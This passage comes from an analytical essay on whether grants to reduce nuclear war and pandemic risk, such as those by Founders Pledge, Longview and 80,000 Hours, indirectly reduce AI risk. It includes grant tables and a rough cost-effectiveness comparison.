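Clare concluded that most of the risk came from failures of cooperation and from new technologies such as advanced AI. He encouraged donors to look for research and diplomacy on emerging technologies because these had less funding than nuclear issues. He especially liked Track II diplomacy, in which scientists, businesspeople and others outside government meet their counterparts from a rival country. Few philanthropists paid for it, and it can continue when official talks break down.

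This reasoning overlaps with the indirect benefit but is broader. Clare noted that the first two routes could lead to catastrophe without anyone firing a missile. A dialogue that eases tension might therefore lower A, the AI risk in a world without a catastrophe. The indirect benefit, by contrast, counts only cases where the dialogue prevents a war. The fifth route comes closest to the indirect benefit, although Clare's example of the later disaster was a pandemic.

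The advice also had a weak numerical basis, because the model Clare published six months later, under the name poppinfresh, left out international tension. Failed cooperation had been one of the two main reasons for preferring diplomacy on emerging technologies.

Founders Pledge returned to the subject with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*. The two organisations call competition over technology a "root driver" of catastrophic risk because it makes governments race, suspect each other and work in secret. They examined seven effects, covering war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technologies. They thought stronger competition would probably raise the risk for most of these, but they were very unsure how large the effects were and, in some cases, whether they were harmful at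 all. Their biggest doubt was whether philanthropists could do much about the competition, since states have strong incentives to compete.

Founders Pledge opens its guide for philanthropists with a more familiar reason for nuclear work: a nuclear war could kill untold millions, cause terrible suffering among the survivors and derail civilisation. That reason would apply even if nobody were developing advanced AI.

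### What Founders Pledge has funded

Founders Pledge makes many of these grants through a fund for global catastrophic risks, and it also advises donors who give separately. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, those donors gave $200,000 in September 2023 for talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts, and about $2.5 million in January 2024 for "Averting Armageddon", a project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

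The fund gave about $1.68 million to ten projects in 2025. The amounts and purposes below come from Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. The last column classifies each project by the most obvious way it could reduce AI risk, either directly or by preventing or limiting a nuclear war.

| Recipient | Amount | What the money pays for | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Research on how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun | Nuclear |
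| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | Talks between American, Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear weapons and catastrophic risks | Nuclear |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI policy between experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Direct |
| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on advanced AI and on AI in biology | Direct |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Expertise for the US government on AI and biosecurity | Direct |
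| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on AGI and superintelligence | Direct |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms-control specialists about advanced AI | Direct |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI | Direct |
| Brookings and Hoover | $50,000 | Briefing US officials on the results of US–China AI talks | Direct |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Informal talks between nuclear experts from rival states | Nuclear |

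By this count, 59% of the money went to projects that address AI directly. The other 41% could reduce AI risk indirectly, but Founders Pledge justifies those three grants by their effect on nuclear danger. The $400,000 project, for example, is meant to help keep a limited nuclear exchange from escalating. Founders Pledge thought that funders paid far less attention to this than to preventing an exchange from starting.

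The fund's reason for its whole strategy is closer to Clare's. Founders Pledge writes that every potentially catastrophic challenge requires international cooperation, and that growing tension between countries such as the United States and China threatens that cooperation. By this reasoning, tension contributes to AI risk as well as to nuclear and biological risk. Founders Pledge doesn't say how much of the value of a nuclear dialogue comes from its effect on AI, so readers can't tell from this reasoning whether that effect changed any decision.

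In 2026 Founders Pledge put more money into direct AI work. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million, some of it from donors outside the fund. The largest, $500,000, went to the research organisation FAR.AI to test whether AI models manipulate people, partly so that European regulators could enforce safety standards. Founders Pledge explained the spending by saying that the risks of frontier AI were "no longer hypothetical".

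The fund continued to fund nuclear work. In October 2026 it gave $100,000 for talks about risks involving both AI and nuclear weapons, $80,000 to study how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear use, and $70,000 to assess a possible centre for monitoring satellites. The centre would be meant to stop governments from mistaking an accident in orbit for an attack on their nuclear command systems.

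### Grants judged by their effect on nuclear danger

Some of Founders Pledge's nuclear money now goes through a group of funders called the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. The other founding members were Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors), the foundation PAX sapiens, and Carnegie Corporation of New York (a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment). The group began in April 2025 with $10.2 million to give away over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025).

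Nearly 500 applicants responded to the consortium's first call for proposals. In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York announced that the consortium would fund twelve projects for a total of $5.44 million. Longview counted more than $68 million in promising proposals in that round, so the grants covered only about 8% of that amount. A lack of money for nuclear work is therefore better documented than a lack of ideas, whether or not the work also helps with AI safety.

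The rules for the second round help test whether the argument guides the consortium. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), published in April, asks for projects with "a credible path to reducing nuclear dangers". A hotline could easily meet that criterion, but showing that it would do a great deal for AI safety would not help an applicant under this criterion unless the hotline also reduced nuclear danger.

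Longview's grants follow a similar logic. It began considering nuclear grants in December 2021, when the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from the field was about to leave a large gap. It was then looking for ways to reduce the most extreme nuclear risks. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* quotes the fund's aim as finding the "highest-leverage interventions to reduce risks from nuclear arsenals".

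AI has since become one of Longview Philanthropy's main interests in nuclear policy, but as a source of nuclear risk. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* lists AI-enabled targeting among the technologies that could upset nuclear deterrence, and the fund pays for research on how such technologies affect command systems and the risk of escalation. The fund's other main focus is competition between the nuclear powers now that New START, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, has expired. The fund's description doesn't discuss how a nuclear war would affect AI development, so it is unclear whether Longview's staff accept the argument.

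One recipient is the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California. Its *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* announces more Longview money for work on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. If the work prevents a faulty AI system from helping to start a war, it reduces p, the probability of a nuclear catastrophe. That could indirectly benefit AI safety, but the stated goal is safe and ethical use of AI in those systems.

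### How 80,000 Hours accepted the reasoning and chose direct work

80,000 Hours guides careers more than it directs money, but it has discussed the choice between indirect and direct work more openly than most funders. In its profile of great power conflict, it says that tense relations could lead countries to neglect safety to develop technology faster. A breakdown in coordination might also make it more likely that someone unintentionally deploys a catastrophically dangerous AI system. Clare also wrote this profile, so its agreement with Founders Pledge is not independent evidence.

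Clare then asks whether somebody worried about these dangers should work on preventing conflict or on one of the dangers directly. Reducing conflict could help with five of them at once: conventional war, nuclear war, bioweapons, AI and future technologies. But he guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times as hard as reducing a specific risk by that amount. If all five benefits were equal, work on conflict would be at most half as effective as work on one specific danger. Conflict work would therefore make sense only for someone at least two or three times better suited to it.

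The calculation is even less favourable for a foundation that cares only about AI, because the foundation could count just one of the five benefits. That benefit is worth at most a tenth of what direct work would achieve, and even a tenth is too high because only part of AI risk depends on conflict between states. Clare called the comparison very rough and thought it could easily be wrong.

Another reason to prefer direct work was that fewer people were doing it. The profile estimates that roughly 13,000 people work on the relevant parts of great-power conflict and cites an earlier estimate that only 400 worked on existential risks from AI. By March 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* said only that fewer than 10,000 people worked on reducing AI risks. The counts may not cover the same kinds of work, so they can't show how fast the field grew. But anyone relying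 on the 30-to-1 difference in staffing would need a newer comparison.

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) says that the organisation would do little or no further research on careers unrelated to AI. It would keep its old articles and still list other jobs on its job board, but with a higher bar for including them. The organisation acknowledged that other fields would become more neglected, and suggested that somebody else might start a careers service for nuclear security or for biosecurity work that doesn't overlap with AI.

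To choose its own projects, 80,000 Hours asks "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely the work relates to AI. In principle, indirect benefits count fully under this test, so a hotline that never carried a message about AI could pass if preventing a war would make the AI transition much safer. In practice, the organisation named nuclear security, apart from its overlap with AI, as a field that others could take over. It did not publish an estimate of how nuclear work scored on the test.

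Two months later, 80,000 Hours stopped listing nuclear weapons as a separate problem. It wrote in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) that nuclear danger was a major part of the worst great-power wars, so the two topics belonged together. It presented the change as a way to tidy the list, so the change is weak evidence of how much it valued nuclear work and no evidence about the indirect benefit to AI safety.

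Great power conflict was still on the list in March 2026, on the grounds that a war could kill billions and that rivalry speeds up dangerous arms races. Those arms races could include a race to build AI, although this isn't stated in the entry.

80,000 Hours has also changed its forecasts. Until January 2026, its strategy page referred to AGI by 2030. It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. This slightly favours the argument because it would mean more time before AGI, but 80,000 Hours has kept its focus on AGI.

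### Pandemic work and AI-assisted weapons

AI is now a large part of the case for funding pandemic work, mainly because it could help people make weapons. In its March 2026 list, 80,000 Hours warns that advances in biotechnology and AI may make devastating biological weapons easier to create. Its strategy also keeps biosecurity within scope where AI increases the danger. These are reasons to prevent AI from causing a pandemic, and they do not depend on how a pandemic would affect AI developers.

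80,000 Hours still gives the older reasons for working on pandemics. It has treated catastrophic pandemics as a top problem since 2016, and its list still opens the case with the number of people past pandemics killed. It also says that if AGI could arrive as early as 2030, biological risks might remain a top priority even for someone who ignored future generations. It estimates current spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year, about a five-hundredth of spending on climate change.

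Founders Pledge made a similar case in its guide to biological catastrophes, arguing that the worst outbreaks would do far more damage than ordinary pandemics yet receive disproportionately little attention. The guide's summary recommends clear and practical projects for that reason. But both of the fund's 2025 grants that mention biosecurity, to INHR and the Institute for Progress, concern biology combined with AI.

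The applicants seeking a grant from the foundation for wastewater monitoring could use these arguments, because their system would also detect AI-designed pathogens. A funder who accepted that reason could make the grant without deciding whether a pandemic would make the AI transition more dangerous.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest philanthropic funders of both AI safety and biosecurity. It does not appear to have published a position on whether reducing nuclear and pandemic risk indirectly helps AI safety. 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving among the organisations whose research and advice it uses to compare problems, but Coefficient Giving does not necessarily share the views of 80,000 Hours. The funder may reject the argument, accept it privately, or never have considered it worth a separate statement.

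### Nuclear work for the benefit of other causes

Some organisations have hoped that nuclear work would help AI safety in a different way. While Aird was drafting his list of goals in late 2021, two people told him that their organisations considered benefits to other causes a major reason for doing nuclear work, though neither said it was the only reason. Aird did not name the organisations, but both were aligned with effective altruism.

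These benefits included skills, contacts and a better reputation. For example, policymakers might notice that several think tanks produced unusually sober and useful nuclear research, then learn that one effective altruist funder supported all of them. They might later take that funder's advice on AI more seriously. Aird also wondered whether the movement needed to repair its credibility with national security officials, which alarming statements about nuclear war and a dramatic video about autonomous weapons could have damaged.

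These benefits don't depend on a war, so the two organisations' reports are not evidence that anyone had adopted the argument. Aird warned that motivated reasoning could inflate such benefits. He was also wary of taking up nuclear work mainly to recruit large numbers of people to effective altruism, because it might look like a bait-and-switch, or be one, if the movement wanted them to work on something else. He was more comfortable with recruitment as a side benefit that the organisers would be willing to admit publicly.

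Founders Pledge applied this idea more explicitly in its 2025 grant to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy, where the connection to AI was the stated purpose. It thought that arms control offered proven methods for managing new threats, but that most arms control specialists knew little about the rapid progress of AI. It paid $100,000 to add advanced AI to their training.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, supported Aird's work on his list. He moved away from nuclear research before finishing the list and published it in a personal capacity, so his ranking of the goals is not the organisation's policy. In earlier work at Rethink Priorities on a direct danger of nuclear war, Luisa Rodriguez estimated an 11% chance that an exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. poppinfresh lowered this estimate to about 5% because other scientists dispute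 the underlying climate research. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have taken a position on how a war would affect AI.

In this debate, only Grilo described effective altruist nuclear funding as a whole, remarking that most of it seemed aimed at the near-term damage of a war and not at permanent totalitarianism. In his exchange with the commenter who appears to be Shulman, he put the total influenced by grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $15.3 million.

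Grilo gave no breakdown of the money in that exchange and said only what the funders' aims seemed to be. Nuclear winter research fits his description fairly well, although some people fund it because they fear extinction. The 2023 talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts fit it less well, since preventing a war prevents both the immediate deaths and any later effect on AI. His description is plausible for part of the money and unproven for the total. If he is right, fear of value lock-in did not motivate most of those grants. He did not ask whether the funders were worried about a reckless AI race after a war, which is another form of the argument.

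### What a grant guided by the argument would look like

If the foundation wrote a call for proposals based on the indirect benefit, it would ask for projects that help prevent wars between the leading AI states and that could start working before the window closes. It would also ask for separate estimates of the lives saved and the effect on AI risk, so that a strong case for saving lives could not hide a weak case for reducing AI risk.

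Crisis communication between the United States and China is the obvious candidate. The two countries already have a hotline, but Founders Pledge lists an article titled "Beijing is unavailable to take your call" among its research on the subject. A good proposal would therefore address why officials don't answer. New equipment would not help much if leaders thought answering looked weak, or if nobody on duty had permission to speak.

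The $400,000 project on ending a nuclear war comes close to what the foundation would want. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* says the project covers communications in a nuclear war, changes to command systems, and the possible effects of advanced AI agents and AI-assisted negotiation. The researchers could also ask what each government would do with its AI companies after a limited nuclear exchange. They might find, for example, that officials planned to take over the companies and suspend outside testing. The foundation could then try to change those plans before any war.

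*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) builds on Founders Pledge's earlier research to propose a different kind of hotline, for emergencies involving AI itself. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, officials could use the hotline to explain what had happened and agree on a response. That use would be direct AI risk work. The hotline might also prevent a war if one government mistook the incident for an attack, and only this effect would belong in the formula for the indirect benefit.

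Another option is to reduce s, the harm a war would do to the AI transition. Founders Pledge helped arrange $300,000 for the Carnegie Endowment's work on the dangers of AI competition between the United States and China. Part of the plan is to build AI safety into future large partnerships between government and industry. Founders Pledge worried that a nationalised AI project could be catastrophically unsafe, with or without a war. But if a war led a government to take over AI development, safety rules already written into such partnerships might survive the takeover. That benefit is an inference, and the grant makes sense without it.

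So funders already make grants for the right activities, but the published record includes none made because preventing or limiting a catastrophe would make AI safer. The fund doesn't give that purpose in its descriptions of its ten grants from 2025 or its three from October 2026, though Founders Pledge's broader concern with great-power tension comes close.

A funder could make the reasoning explicit with a short calculation. By the averages in the resilient foods paper, $250,000 spent on AI safety lowers AI risk by 0.000045 percentage points. Given the nuclear experts' yearly risk, a ten-year window and an average s of 2 points, which allows for wars that would not involve a leading AI power, nuclear war contributes about 0.05 points to AI risk. A dialogue that cost $250,000, like the one at Pacific Forum, would lower AI risk as much as the AI grant if it cut the probability of a nuclear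 catastrophe by about one part in 1,100. If AI safety money is ten times as productive as the paper's averages suggest, the dialogue would have to cut that probability by one part in 110.

Nobody could check afterwards whether a few meetings had achieved either figure. The applicants could still explain who would attend, which officials would hear the results, and what those officials might do differently in a crisis. The foundation could compare those answers with a direct AI proposal of the same size, and it would at least know how much the dialogue would need to accomplish.
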